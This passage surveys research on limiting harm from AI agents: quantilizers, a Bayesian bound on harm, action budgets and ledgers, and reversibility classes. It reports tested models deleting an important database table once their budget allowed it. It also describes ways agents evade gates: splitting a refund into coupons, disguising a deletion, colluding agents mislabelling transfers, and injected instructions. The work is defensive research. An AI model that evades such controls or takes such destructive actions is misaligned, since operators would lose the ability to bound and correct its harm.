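If q is 0.01 and the base distribution has an expected cost of $10 per action, the quantilizer's expected cost is at most $1,000 per action. It reaches that limit if 1 percent of the employee's actions cost $1,000 each, the others cost nothing, and the costly actions happen to score highest. The employee's actions then cost $10 on average, but the quantilizer chooses only among the costly ones, so each of its actions costs $1,000.

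The quantilizer never uses the cost function, so the limit also holds for kinds of harm that nobody thought of. When c(a) is the probability that action a causes a disaster, the theorem limits the probability that the quantilizer causes one. If the employee causes a disaster in 1 action in a million, the quantilizer does so in at most 1 in 10,000. The theorem limits only expected harm, so a single action can still do any amount of harm.

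The limit on harm weakens quickly if the agent quantilizes each step separately. A fraud might take ten steps, each of which a careful employee would take 1 percent of the time, independently of the others. The employee would complete the fraud with a probability of 1 in 10²⁰. If each step in turn scores in the top 1 percent, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 completes it with certainty. The factor of 100 for one step becomes 100¹⁰ for all ten. Taylor showed that ordinary quantilizers do badly in repeated games.

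Quantilizing once over complete ten-step plans restores the factor of 100, but it requires a base distribution over whole plans. It also makes the agent less useful, because choosing from the best 1 percent of plans is only about as selective as keeping the best 63 percent of options at each of the ten steps (0.63¹⁰ ≈ 0.01).

**Disasters in the base distribution.** The theorem's limit on harm is a multiple of the risk already in the base distribution. If employees accidentally delete a live database in 1 of 2,000 maintenance jobs, and deletion scores well because it frees up storage, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 may delete it in up to 5 percent of jobs. If such disasters are too rare to appear in the records, as the refund agent's million-dollar failures could be, the operator will also underestimate the base cost and calculate too low a limit.

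Critics object that a quantilizer amounts to an optimizer with a very short output. In a numbered list of random draws from the base distribution, about 1 entry in 100 belongs to the top 1 percent. An optimizer that can only name a position on the list therefore needs about seven bits, plus a constant, to do as well as a quantilizer with q = 0.01. The critics conclude that if restricting an AI's output to a few bits does not make it safe, quantilizing does not either.

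The objection is right about performance, and it suggests a simple way to approximate a quantilizer by drawing 100 actions from the base distribution and taking the best. No action is then more than 100 times as likely as under the base distribution, so the same limit on harm holds. This protection comes from the base distribution, and keeping outputs short does not provide it. A command that deletes a database may be only a few characters long, and an optimizer that can write any short command could choose it, no matter how rarely a careful employee would.

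### A Bayesian bound on the probability of harm

An agent could submit each proposed action to a system that estimates its risk, instead of imitating careful people. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) ask how such a system can avoid underestimating the risk when it does not know which theory of the world is true.

The system starts by assigning a prior probability to each theory in a collection. It then uses Bayes' rule to update these to posterior probabilities as observations arrive, which raises the probability of theories that predicted the observations well and lowers that of the others. Each theory also assigns a probability of harm to every proposed action. Harm is a yes-or-no event here, so the result is a bound on the probability of harm.

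Suppose three theories remain, and an agent proposes to run a certain command:

| Theory | Posterior probability | Probability of harm | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.01 | 0.006 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.20 | 0.060 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.050 |

Averaging over the theories gives a harm probability of 11.6 percent, which is too low if B or C is true. Using the theory that predicts the highest probability of harm, whatever its posterior, gives 50 percent. But a system that did this would block almost every action, since some far-fetched theory predicts harm from nearly any of them. Bengio and colleagues look for a theory that is plausible and also predicts a high probability of harm.

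The first result assumes that the observations are independent and come from the same distribution. The cautious theory is the one with the largest product of posterior probability and probability of harm. In the example this is B, so the estimated probability of harm is 20 percent. According to the theorem, after enough observations, the true probability of harm is no greater than the cautious theory's estimate.

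With enough data, the true theory has a higher posterior than any other. Let p* and h* be its posterior and harm probability, and let p and h be those of the cautious theory. Then p*h ≥ ph because p* ≥ p, and ph ≥ p*h* because the cautious theory has the largest product of posterior and harm probability. So p*h ≥ p*h*, and dividing by p* gives h ≥ h*.

The theorem does not establish how many observations are enough. If C were the true theory in the example, the 20 percent estimate would be wrong, and the operator could not tell that more data were needed. Bengio and colleagues note that stronger assumptions can yield a rate of convergence.

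An agent's observations are not independent, because its actions affect what it sees next. The paper's second result covers this case. For any small failure probability δ, there is at least a 1 − δ probability that the true theory's posterior never falls below δ times its prior. This holds because the inverse of the true theory's posterior does not rise on average when that theory generates the data. A positive quantity with this property has at most a 5 percent chance of ever reaching 20 times its starting value, which gives the bound for δ = 0.05.

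The system can therefore keep every theory whose posterior is at least a fraction α of the combined posterior of that theory and all those ranked above it. It then uses the highest harm probability among the theories it keeps. If α is less than δ times the true theory's prior, then with probability at least 1 − δ, this figure is at least as high as the true harm probability at all times and for all actions. In the example, an α of 0.2 keeps A and B and gives a harm probability of 20 percent, while an α of 0.05 also keeps C and gives 50 percent.

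The required α can be tiny. With 1,024 equally likely theories and δ at 5 percent, α must be below about 1 in 20,000. If δ is 1 in 10,000, the failure probability RobotCorp wanted for its whole safety case, α must be below about 1 in 10 million. The operator also needs to know a lower limit on the true theory's prior. With 1,024 equally likely theories, each prior is 1 in 1,024, but an infinite list has no positive lower limit because the priors must add up to 1.

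### The true theory must be on the list

Both results assume that the true theory is among those considered and has a prior above zero. Bengio and colleagues show what can go wrong otherwise. Suppose a fair coin is tossed repeatedly, but the system considers only two theories, one in which the coin lands heads 90 percent of the time and one in which it lands heads 10 percent of the time. The system becomes almost certain of one theory, then of the other, and keeps switching no matter how many tosses it sees.

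*A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary*, an unsigned note on the paper, argues that assuming the list contains the true theory is circular, because checking this would require knowing that the system's picture of the world is adequate, which is much of what the guarantee was meant to provide. The note goes slightly too far in claiming that there is no fallback if the assumption fails, since Bengio and colleagues give a version of their convergence result in which the posterior concentrates on the theories closest to the truth. But this version covers only the independent case and does not include the harm bound. The theory that best predicts ordinary observations may still be badly wrong about a rare disaster.

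The assumption is stronger than necessary in one respect. The bound holds if some theory the system has kept predicts at least as much harm as the true theory does. A designer could therefore add deliberately pessimistic theories instead of finding the true one. However, the system would then reject more harmless actions, and the designer would still have to foresee which kinds of harm to be pessimistic about.

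Data also cannot separate two theories that have made the same predictions so far. For example, one theory may predict real harm and another recorded harm. Their predictions match as long as the records are accurate, so the system cannot learn in advance which theory describes real harm. If α is small enough, the system will probably keep both theories until the recording first fails. An agent could then avoid tampering with the records, provided the true theory counts tampering as harm.

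### From the theorem to a working guardrail

Bengio and colleagues tested their bounds in a simple game. An agent chooses among ten actions, up to 25 times, and tries to get a high reward. The average rewards depend on a hidden list of ten zeros and ones, one of 1,024 possible lists. If a reward exceeds a threshold, the game "explodes" and ends, so pursuing high rewards conflicts with safety. A guardrail blocks any action whose estimated chance of causing an explosion is too high.

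Over 10,000 games, the results depended heavily on α. With a very small α, the guardrail blocked almost every action, so there were few explosions but little reward. With α close to 1, it rarely intervened and explosions were frequent. Values in between performed about as well as averaging over the theories, sometimes a little better and sometimes worse. The theorem's advantage over averaging is therefore clearest when α is so small that the agent hardly does anything. The game was also a favourable test, because the true theory was always on the list.

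One guardrail in the experiment knew the true theory and blocked actions with more than a 10 percent chance of an explosion, but agents still died often because the permitted risk per action was too high. At exactly 10 percent per action, 25 actions would cause an explosion in 93 percent of games. An agent that takes 1,000 actions a day would need a limit of about 1 in 10 million per action to keep the daily chance of harm below 1 in 10,000, and the risk estimates would have to be accurate at that scale.

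Outside such games, nobody can list all the theories and calculate their posteriors exactly. Bengio and colleagues suggest training neural networks to approximate the posteriors and to search for cautious theories. They leave open how to turn a natural-language description of harm into something a theory can assign a probability to, and how to keep the system from being far too cautious. Approximation also creates a new risk, because the theorem covers only exact posteriors. An agent whose actions are screened using a neural network's estimates may learn to find actions whose danger the network underestimates.

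## Action budgets: limiting how much an agent may do, spend or put at risk

An action budget limits how much an agent may do, spend or put at risk before it must stop or ask for permission. In the simplest kind, a counter outside the model adds up tool calls, minutes or dollars and blocks the next action once the total reaches the limit. This counter doesn't use a risk estimate, so the agent can't exploit errors in one. The refund agent's hard cap of $1 billion a day relies on such a counter.

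Other budgets weight each action by the loss it could cause. They allow more useful work under the same limit, but someone has to estimate the losses.

### Limits on attempts and time

Even a time limit can be enforced incorrectly, as happened in Bhardwaj and colleagues' own software. Each of the 69 tasks in their catalogue had a time limit that the operator could read before each run. But the software checked the limit only between attempts, so it could not stop an attempt already under way. One task with a 120-second limit ran for more than 300 seconds before an unrelated default setting ended it.

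Enforcing the limits exposed a second fault: some of them were too short. In 65 of the tasks, the limit was 60 seconds for up to ten attempts. The tests had always passed because the demonstration program needed only 0.4 seconds per attempt. Real agents took a median of 48 seconds per attempt, so they barely had time for one. Nobody had a reason to notice this while the limits were not enforced.

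Bhardwaj and colleagues now interrupt any attempt that runs longer than 90 seconds. They reserve part of that time for the agent to write down what it has done, because granting an extra turn after the deadline would have made the real limit longer than the declared one. The limit still excludes the program that checks the finished work, which by default may run for another 90 seconds. For every declared limit, they recommend asking which test would fail if somebody deleted the code that enforces it. If none would, the tests don't show that the limit is enforced.

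Separate limits may also fail to limit the whole job. If each step has its own repair allowance, two steps can send work back to each other forever without using up either allowance. Bhardwaj and colleagues had to give the whole job a single allowance to prove that it ends.

### Counting actions

In *AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations* (2025), Takayuki Osogami of IBM Research proposes using the number of consecutive actions an agent takes as a basis for regulation. Existing rules often use the amount of computation used to train a model, but Osogami points out that much of an agent's planning ability comes from computation while it runs. Regulators also cannot observe everything an agent affects, but the agent's own actions are easy to record.

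Under the proposal, an agent may take T actions in a row without human involvement once there is enough evidence that all sequences of T − 1 actions carry a very low risk. It must then consult a human. A developer would give the regulator a list of permitted actions, the limit, and safety evidence from shorter sequences. The count could include only actions with outside effects, and not internal reasoning. If several agents work together, their actions would be counted jointly.

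The required evidence is hard to obtain. An agent with only ten possible actions can combine them into 10 billion different sequences of ten, so testers can try only a small sample. The step from T − 1 to T may also matter a great deal, for example if nine harmless actions prepare a payment and the tenth sends it. Osogami accepts that length is not a direct measure of risk and offers the rule as a baseline for preventing global catastrophes, with no solution yet for agents that combine their actions by chance. The paper also suggests that the agent could track its own actions and have the limit built into its objective. This would weaken the limit by making it depend on the agent's behaviour again, which an external counter avoids.

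For everyday losses, counting actions has a more basic problem. *The Irreversibility Budget* (Mohammadi and Bindschaedler, 2026) argues that a limit on the number of actions is either unsafe or uselessly strict, because a cancelled draft order, a completed order and a signed long-term contract leave very different losses. Suppose a purchasing agent can draft orders for free, place orders of up to $50,000, and sign contracts that could each lose $1 million. Its owner wants to lose at most $250,000 a day. A limit of five actions a day would keep losses from orders within that amount, but five contracts could lose $5 million. If the owner treats every action as a possible contract, the limit has to be zero, because a single contract could lose more than $250,000, and the agent can't even draft an order.

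### Capital thresholds in automated trading

When possible losses are financial, a budget can limit money instead of actions. American regulators already require this for automated trading. Under the market access rule, adopted in 2010, brokers must set credit and capital thresholds in advance and have controls to block orders that would exceed them. The thresholds apply to each customer and to the firm as a whole.

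Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of US share trading, lost over $460 million in 2012 after failing to connect its limits to its orders. According to the US Securities and Exchange Commission's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013), a technician had failed to replace obsolete code on one of eight servers, and on 1 August Knight's order router used that code to process 212 customer orders. The code had once counted the shares traded for each order and stopped when the order was complete, but Knight had moved the counter in 2005 without retesting the code. The router therefore kept sending orders, which led to 4 million trades in about 45 minutes.

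The account that collected the unwanted shares had a position limit of $2 million, but no automatic control enforced it. When the router stopped, Knight held about $6.65 billion in long and short positions, over 3,000 times the limit. Its main monitoring tool showed trades only after they had happened, sent no alerts and did not display the limits, so the person watching had to know them. Knight paid $12 million to settle the case, without admitting or denying the findings. The case was the first enforcement action under the rule, according to *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC*, a summary by the law firm WilmerHale.

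Some of Knight's trading groups had position limits that ignored orders already sent but not yet filled. An agent's budget can fail in the same way if it counts only completed payments, because the agent may start a hundred payments before the first one is added to the total.

### Charging for what cannot be undone

A budget measured only in money doesn't limit how much data an agent may delete or how much information it may disclose. *The Controllability Trap* (Sahoo, 2026) proposes an "irreversibility budget" for military AI agents. Each tool call gets a score from 0 for a fully reversible action, such as a database query, to 1 for a fully irreversible one, such as transmitting an authorisation to release a weapon. When the total score reaches the budget, the agent must pause until a human authorises it to continue.

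In Sahoo's example, eight surveillance drones have a budget of 5.0 each, or 40.0 in total, but a joint budget of only 25.0. The group may therefore have to pause even though no single drone has used up its own budget. The commander sets and replenishes the budgets, while the procurement agency verifies the scores and checks that nothing can bypass the limit.

This separates the power to set a limit from the job of checking it, but the scores are a poor measure of harm because no action can score more than 1, however much damage it does. A budget of 5.0 would, by itself, allow an agent to transmit five weapon-release authorisations before pausing.

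Mohammadi and Bindschaedler instead charge each action a price equal to a quantile of its residual loss, the loss that remains after every available undo, refund or repair. At the 95 percent level, the residual loss has a 95 percent chance of being no higher than the charge, so the charge is a value at risk for a single action. In their simulated purchases, the buyer recovers 75 percent of the purchase price on average, but the amount varies, so the 95 percent charge is 52 percent of the purchase price. A $15,000 order therefore uses $7,800 of the budget, although its average loss is $3,750.

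A quantile can miss rare losses. Each of the refund agent's actions succeeds 99.9 percent of the time, so its 95 percent charge is zero, and the agent could issue refunds forever without using any of its budget. The expected shortfall at the same level would be $4 per action. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler chose value at risk because it is familiar and takes little computation to simulate. They acknowledge that expected shortfall has better mathematical properties, and their design would also work with it.

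The charge goes to several ledgers at once. One belongs to the agent, another to the workflow in which it takes part, and a third to the tenant, the organisation that owns the whole fleet. Each ledger has a budget and records both the charges for completed actions and the charges reserved for actions under way. When an agent proposes an action, the gate takes these steps:

1. It obtains the charge from a trusted pricing service, never from the agent.
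2. It adds the charge to the completed and reserved charges in each ledger. If the sum exceeds the budget in any of them, it refuses the action.
3. Otherwise it reserves the charge in all the ledgers, and the action can proceed.

Suppose an agent wants to place a $20,000 order whose budget charge is $10,400. The agent has $15,000 left in its budget and the workflow has $40,000, but the tenant has only $7,000, so the gate refuses the order and leaves all three ledgers unchanged. The gate checks the budgets and reserves the charge in one indivisible operation, so two agents cannot both spend the tenant's last $7,000. If an agent cancels an action, the gate releases the reservation.

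The gate also classifies each action, using the tool's identity and the details of the request. If it does not recognise an action, it deducts the largest amount that could apply from the agent's budget. A compromised agent therefore cannot reduce the deduction by describing a non-refundable payment as refundable. People still have to trust whoever set the deductions and wrote the rules for recognising actions.

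### Fifty purchasing agents

Mohammadi and Bindschaedler tested the design in a simulation of 50 purchasing agents, each responsible for one product line. Each agent could place orders of up to $50,000, with a limit on how often it could order. The tenant was willing to risk $250,000 in a trading day. On a quiet day the agents used about 85 percent of that budget, but an alert about rising prices then gave all of them a reason to buy at once.

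With only the individual limits, the fleet's losses exceeded the tenant's tolerance in all 300 runs, averaging 2.4 times the tolerance, even though every order was within its limit. Losses grew with the size of the fleet. Ten agents stayed within the tolerance, but losses reached 9.7 times the tolerance with 200 agents and 48 times, or about $12 million, with 1,000. The shared budget kept losses within the tolerance in every run at all these sizes, at an average of about 48 percent of it.

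Stopping the fleet after losses appear is less effective. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler also simulated a circuit breaker that halts all agents when observed losses reach $250,000. Losses ended slightly above the tolerance when the breaker received loss figures instantly. They ended at 2.2 times the tolerance when the figures arrived 50 time steps late, a delay as long as the whole buying rush. Knight's monitoring tool had the same weakness because it also reported trades that had already happened.

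Under the shared budget, all routine orders went through before the alert, but only 14 percent of orders did during the rush. Once the budget was used up, even routine orders had to wait until the next period. Allowing a human authority to approve up to 50 further actions restored 93 percent of the later work and added $75,000 of risk. The design records these approvals in a separate account so they don't raise the original limit unnoticed.

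An attacker can also use up the budget on purpose to block everybody else's work. When one workflow misbehaved in the simulation, another could complete only 48 percent of its normal work. Limiting the misbehaving workflow to 60 percent of the tenant's budget raised that share to 89 percent. The length of the budget period also matters, because the budget resets each time. An attacker who spread purchases over three periods got 72 percent of them through.

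### Declared charges and realised losses

The ledger guarantees only that total charges stay within the budget. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler distinguish this bound on declared charges from a bound on realised loss, which also requires the charges to be accurate. The bound on declared charges assumes that the gate can identify which agent is acting, that all ledgers show the same balance, and that repeating a message does not count an action twice. The bound on realised loss also depends on prices, action types and correlations.

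Their own tests show how easily realised losses can exceed the limit while the ledger still shows a balance within budget:

| Change to the simulation | Runs in which losses exceeded the tolerance |
|---|---|
| Correct charges, budget equal to the tolerance | 0 percent |
| Charges at half their correct level | 32 percent |
| Budget at twice the tolerance | 33 percent |
| Colluding agents pass off final transfers as refundable | 77 percent |
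| The alert also lowers average recovery from 75 to 25 percent | 59 percent |

The second and third rows are almost the same because halving every charge has the same effect as doubling the budget. A $250,000 budget normally allows about $481,000 of purchases. With charges halved, it allows $962,000, on which the average loss is about $240,000, so a slightly unlucky run exceeds the tolerance. Charging too much is safer, but at four times the correct charge, the agents could carry out only 5 percent of the purchases they proposed. An operator would notice the refused purchases but would get no warning that charges were too low.

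The fourth row removes the gate's protection against false descriptions, so it measures how much the budget depends on that protection.

The problem in the last row is the hardest to fix. The charges are based on the assumption that each order's recovery is independent of the others, but if every buyer tries to cancel in the same falling market, they all recover less. A full ledger still contains $481,000 of purchases, and at 25 percent recovery the average loss on them would be $361,000. Raising the charges during the rush helped only if the system reacted almost immediately. With a delay of five time steps, losses still exceeded the tolerance in 39 percent of runs, and with a delay of ten, raising the charges worked no better than leaving them alone.

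A tenant could avoid this problem by charging the full price of every order. In this simulation an order can never lose more than its price, so $250,000 would then be a hard cap on losses even if every agent failed at once. But the budget would allow only about half as many purchases. In a test that mixed refundable and final actions, charging by residual loss allowed 1.8 times as much value as charging the full price. However, charging by residual loss replaces the hard cap with a probability bound that depends on estimated recoveries. A safety case should therefore state which charge it uses.

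Agents tend to take the same action when they meet the same situation. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler analysed 38,452 recorded runs from τ-bench and AgentDojo, a benchmark in which attackers hide instructions in material that agents read. On average, a single planted instruction led to the same external action in 84 percent of the runs that encountered it. The τ-bench runs also showed strong agreement, which is less surprising because agents that receive the same refund request should often make the same refund. These records support the assumption that agents' actions are correlated, but they don't show how correlated the resulting losses are. The simulation's designers also set its prices themselves instead of deriving them from real losses.

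### Reserve capital for each action

Chen (2026), in *Insuring Every Action*, approaches the same problem from insurance. Before an action takes effect, Chen's gate sets aside a reserve for the additional loss it might cause compared with a safe alternative. If the remaining budget does not cover the reserve, the gate carries out the alternative. The design sorts all actions into seven classes:

| Class | Example | What happens if the budget is too small |
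|---|---|---|
| Reading | View an order | Needs no reserve |
| Adding data | Save an internal note | Needs no reserve |
| Small payment | Issue a coupon below a fixed cap | Needs no reserve |
| Changing data | Update an address | The gate records the change without applying it |
| Destroying data | Delete a database table | The gate logs the proposed deletion |
| Large payment | Issue a refund above the cap | The gate drafts it for human approval |
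| External commitment | Email a customer | The gate passes it to a human |

The model never holds the credentials for these actions. It receives permission for one action in one state of the system, and the permission expires if that state changes before the action takes place. Reading needs no reserve because Chen leaves the pricing of privacy losses to future work, but the gate keeps a separate budget for reading.

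Chen bounds the probability that total losses exceed total reserves. Suppose an agent takes T actions, and each action's loss has at most an α/T chance of exceeding its reserve, whatever has happened before. The chance that at least one loss exceeds its reserve is then at most the sum of these chances, α, so total losses stay within total reserves with probability at least 1 − α. The losses need not be independent, but each reserve must remain adequate when other losses have already occurred.

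For the refund agent, with 1,000 actions a day and α at 5 percent, each reserve must be sufficient with 99.995 percent probability. A $100 reserve meets this condition because million-dollar failures affect only 1 action in 10 million, well below the 0.005 percent allowed. The operator would need $100,000 in reserves each day, and a million-dollar failure could still exceed them. Chen has not yet tested on new data whether the reserves in the experiments meet the condition.

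The experiments covered a database, a simulated refund service, and recorded retail and airline runs from τ-bench. Chen measured the budget at which the gate released half of the agent's authority, giving more weight to more consequential actions. That budget was 289 units for refunds, 576 for retail, 1,014 for airlines and 6,457 for the database, a 22-fold range. Actions that are harder to reverse required larger reserves, so an operator cannot simply copy a budget from one kind of work to another.

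In the refund simulation, the average loss without any limit was $302, including a cost for wrongly refusing customers. A moderate budget of 400 units released 63 percent of the agent's authority and reduced the loss to $52.

The database results show a weakness of a single total budget. With budgets up to 6,250 units, the gate blocked every table deletion. At 6,500, the budget covered the reserve for one deletion, and the agent deleted a table in 53 percent of runs. The average loss rose from $227 to $947, not far below the roughly $1,075 without any limit. A total budget doesn't prevent a disastrous action that fits within it, so an operator who wants to allow many small changes but no deletions also needs a limit on each action.

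Chen also tested three models on a live database, but no larger frontier models. With a budget of 500 units, the gate prevented all losses in 30 trials, but this was easy because the budget was too small for any of the risky actions in the two tasks. After the first refusal, the models proposed an average of 1.0 to 2.4 further actions that needed a reserve. A budget of 6,500 units was large enough to let the models delete an important table. Two of them did so in all five trials, and the third did so in two.

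### Splitting actions to avoid the charge

An agent can get around a limit on each action by splitting a large action into small ones. In one of Chen's tests, a $500 refund needed a reserve of 675 units, so the gate refused it under a budget of 500. Ten $50 coupons were each small enough to need no reserve, so the same $500 went out.

Chen's revised rule solves this by basing the reserve on the running total. It requires no reserve for the first $50 and $1.50 for each dollar after that, so a total of E dollars needs 1.5 × (E − 50). Ten coupons now need a reserve of 1.5 × 450 = $675, the same as the single refund. Each new coupon adds only the difference between the reserves for the new and old totals. When these differences are added up, the intermediate totals cancel out, so splitting an amount into more pieces doesn't change the reserve. The companion paper *Foundations of a Time-Consistent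 Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) proves this as a theorem.

Under this rule, the agent could still send seven coupons before its budget runs out, since the first needs no units and the next six need 75 each. Chen therefore adds up the reserve for a whole group of payments before allowing any of them. This works only if the gate has information linking the payments. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler's ledger also limits splitting but doesn't fully prevent it. When colluding agents tried to move $1.5 million in small pieces, individual limits let all of it through, while the shared ledger stopped them after $459,000. Limiting each agent's share of the budget reduced the amount that got through to $200,000.

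The theorem applies only within what Chen calls a boundary, the set of actions that share a running total. In the refund test, the boundary covers payments from one merchant to one customer over a certain period, so an agent that gave $50 to each of 1,000 customers would spend $50,000 without needing any reserve. Another companion paper, *Gaming-Resistant Insurance Contracts for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), considers an operator who splits $1,000 of refunds into ten parts of $100 by opening new sessions, relabelling the actions or sending them through other agents. The operator pays nothing if the contract gives each part its own free allowance of $100, but is charged $500 if the contract adds up everything under the same operator's control. To add these up, the insurer has to recognise which sessions and agents belong to the same operator.

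An agent can evade an action budget by disguising an action as well as by splitting it. In another of Chen's tests, an agent sent a command to delete a table through a general-purpose database tool. The gate classified the command as an ordinary external commitment, reserved 230 units instead of 1,000, and let it through. Chen fixed this by having the gate read the command before setting the reserve, but the fix covers only the database commands in the test. It also does not stop an agent that obtains the database password and bypasses the gate.

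## Reversibility: which actions can be undone, by whom and for how long

An operator who charges an agent's budget for residual loss has to know which actions somebody can undo. A button marked "undo" does not settle this. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, set three conditions for exact restoration:

- Somebody recorded the prior state in full, either in a version history or in a copy made before the action.
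- The actor can write that state back with the permissions it already has, without another person's help.
- Nobody outside has seen, received or acted on the change.

Suppose an agent overwrites a company's price list by mistake. If the last backup was made the night before, it lacks the morning's edits and the first condition fails. If only an administrator can restore the backup, the second fails. If a customer has already ordered at the wrong price, the third fails, even if the company can restore the file exactly.

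### Restoration, compensation and logging

Compensation is weaker than restoration. It is a further action that makes up for an earlier one, such as a refund or a published correction, but it leaves some difference behind. A customer who gets a refund has still gone without the money for a few days. The difference can also be tiny. In one of Waghmare and Sufi's tests, an agent created a table with automatically numbered rows in SQLite, a small database program, and then deleted it. The internal table that SQLite had set up to track the numbers remained, though empty, so Waghmare and Sufi class creating a table as compensable rather than restorable.

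A log alone doesn't make an action reversible. An entry that reads "agent updated the price list" doesn't contain the old prices. Even a log that does contain them doesn't give the agent permission to restore them, and it can't change what a customer has already seen.

Someone also has to judge whether the difference that remains after compensation is acceptable, and people disagree about this. In *Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents*, Li, CH-Wang and colleagues (2026) asked 230 people to compare plans for repairing damage that an agent had done to a computer system. Two people independently rated each of 130 pairs of plans, and their agreement was 0.15 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. On the whole, people preferred quick, narrowly targeted repairs to thorough ones. A safety case that counts compensated losses as repaired should therefore name the people who accepted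 the compensation, because the operator may be satisfied with a refund that the customer finds inadequate.

Many ways of undoing an action also expire. *NaSh* (2025), a design for a command shell that takes instructions in ordinary language, proposes that every online service return a deadline for undoing each request. If one request triggers others, the earliest deadline applies to them all. For example, if an agent books a hotel it can cancel within 24 hours and a flight it can cancel within two, it has only two hours to cancel the whole trip. Some services may also reverse an action but keep the payment. *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* defines a change as reversible only if the agent alone can undo it freely and instantly, within time and cost thresholds set by contract.

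### Reversible harm can still be severe

A compensable action can do grave harm before anyone compensates for it. If an agent wrongly freezes a shop's bank account, the bank can lift the freeze a week later and pay for the inconvenience, but by then the shop may have failed to pay its staff. Conversely, an action that can't be undone may do little harm, such as sending a thank-you note with a spelling mistake.

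*AURA-Eval* (2026), a framework for testing agents, therefore scores intensity of harm and reversibility separately. The intensity score depends on what the action directly does, so a transfer of $500,000 scores higher than one of $500. The reversibility score depends on recovery, so a deleted file that the user can get back instantly counts as fully reversible. A gate based only on reversibility would treat the two transfers alike. Waghmare and Sufi likewise say that their classes do not replace limits on severity.

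### Five classes of reversibility

Waghmare and Sufi sort actions into five classes and suggest a policy for each. One example comes from Git, a program that records successive versions of files in "commits".

| Class | What recovery takes | Example | Suggested policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing, because nothing outside changes | Read from a database | Act |
| R1, restorable | Exact restoration, under the three conditions | Make a commit in Git | Act, then notify |
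| R2, compensable | A known further action, at a limited and knowable cost | Create a database table | Ask, or use a pre-approved budget |
| R3, hard to recover | Another person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Close a browser tab | Ask every time |
| R4, irreversible | Nothing can recall the effect or make it good | Send content to an outsider | Never act autonomously |

An action with several effects gets the class of its worst effect. Rules can lower the class when the details of a request show that it is harmless, for example when the agent only previews an edit. Any action the classifier doesn't recognise goes into R4.

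An operator can also lower an action's class by saving the prior state first. The gate must receive confirmation of the saved copy before the action starts. If the save fails, the original class applies. Saving a copy cannot lower the class of a disclosure. The classifier doesn't make the copies or check that they are complete, so the operator has to provide evidence that they exist and are complete.

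*Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) logs an agent's tool calls and, after a failure, runs a matching compensation for each. If it finds no compensation for a tool, it assumes that the tool has no side effects, which is the opposite of Waghmare and Sufi's default. A missing entry can therefore leave a mistaken payment in place after the rollback. That error is unsafe for a harm bound, unlike a missing entry in Waghmare and Sufi's list, which leads to an unnecessary request for approval.

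Waghmare and Sufi classified 536 tools on 20 servers that use the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to tools. They put 333 in R0, 31 in R1, 18 in R2, 39 in R3 and 115 in R4. Of the 203 tools that change anything, more than half are irreversible by default and fewer than a quarter are restorable or compensable. The classifications are draft judgements, made with AI help, about what the tools can do. They don't show how often agents use each tool.

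The protocol lets a tool's supplier mark it as read-only or destructive, but these marks cannot show that an action is compensable. Waghmare and Sufi translated the marks into classes, which differed from those in their own list for 118 of 481 comparable tools. Using the translated marks would have let 20 tools run without the approval that the list required.

### How well the classes held up

Sufi reviewed 150 of the tools and rated 148. The ratings matched the list for 75 tools, were stricter for 67 and were more lenient for six. Agreement was high at the two ends of the scale, with matches for 28 of 34 tools in R0 and 30 of 34 in R4. It was poor in the middle, where Sufi agreed on only one of the 31 tools listed as restorable and rated the other 30 as harder to undo.

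The disagreement about R1 matters most because it is the only class in which the suggested policy lets an agent change things without asking or drawing on a budget. If the stricter ratings are right, a harm bound that assumes these actions cause no loss is too low. The review is not enough to settle which ratings are right, because Sufi, a co-author, did it alone and approved an AI's proposals in batches for 139 of the ratings. Part of the disagreement is about scope. The list leaves out incidental notifications, such as an automatic message telling colleagues that a file has changed, while a strict reviewer may count them as disclosure.

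Waghmare and Sufi then replayed 2,158 recorded runs by one model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, on AgentDojo and τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, and counted the actions for which their gate would have required approval. An attacker's planted instruction had succeeded in 47 runs, and in 29 of these they could attribute the success to a particular action. The gate would have stopped all 29 actions, compared with 18 for a simple rule that requires approval for writes but not for reads. In 1,209 runs without an attack, the gate would have required approval 1,904 times and the simple rule 1,895 times, or about 1.6 times per run for each.

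All 11 additional catches come from how the gate handles web requests. Once an agent has read any data, the gate treats a later request for a web page as a possible leak, because the page's address can carry data to whoever runs the site. When Waghmare and Sufi counted web requests as ordinary reads, the gate caught 18 actions, the same number as the simple rule. So the experiment is better evidence for watching outgoing requests than for having five classes.

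The attacks were not a random sample. Even if they had been, catching all 29 would not rule out a miss rate of nearly 10 percent at 95 percent confidence. A replay also can't show whether users would have refused the dangerous requests or what the agent would have tried next. Waghmare and Sufi therefore do not claim that the whole list is accurate or that the gate reduces harm in real use.

### When undoing erases someone else's work

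A restored file can match its old version exactly and still represent a loss. In another of Waghmare and Sufi's experiments, an agent edited a file and a second person then made a legitimate edit. They tried three ways of undoing the agent's change, each on four versions of the file:

| What happened after the agent's edit | Restore the whole old file | Restore only if nobody has edited since | Merge the versions |
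|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Restores the file | Restores the file | Restores the file |
| Someone edited another paragraph | Erases that person's work | Changes nothing | Removes only the agent's edit |
| Someone edited the same line | Erases that person's work | Changes nothing | Changes nothing |

Restoring the whole file brought back the original text for all four versions, so a test that only compared the file with the original would have counted every case as a success.

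Git's usual command for undoing a commit removes the latest one. In one test, a colleague had made a commit after the agent's, and the command removed the colleague's commit from the branch and left the agent's in place, although the colleague's file remained on disk. In another test, the agent's commit completed a merge of two lines of work. Undoing it restored the files but not the markers Git uses to recognize a merge in progress. Making a commit is one of the 31 actions listed as restorable, but that label needs a condition.

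SQLite had the same weakness as the files. An agent created a table and somebody else added a row to it. Deleting the table to undo the agent's action restored the database's original state, but also deleted the other person's row. A safer method worked for undoing changes to values. The researchers saved the old value and wrote it back only if the current value was still the one the agent had written.

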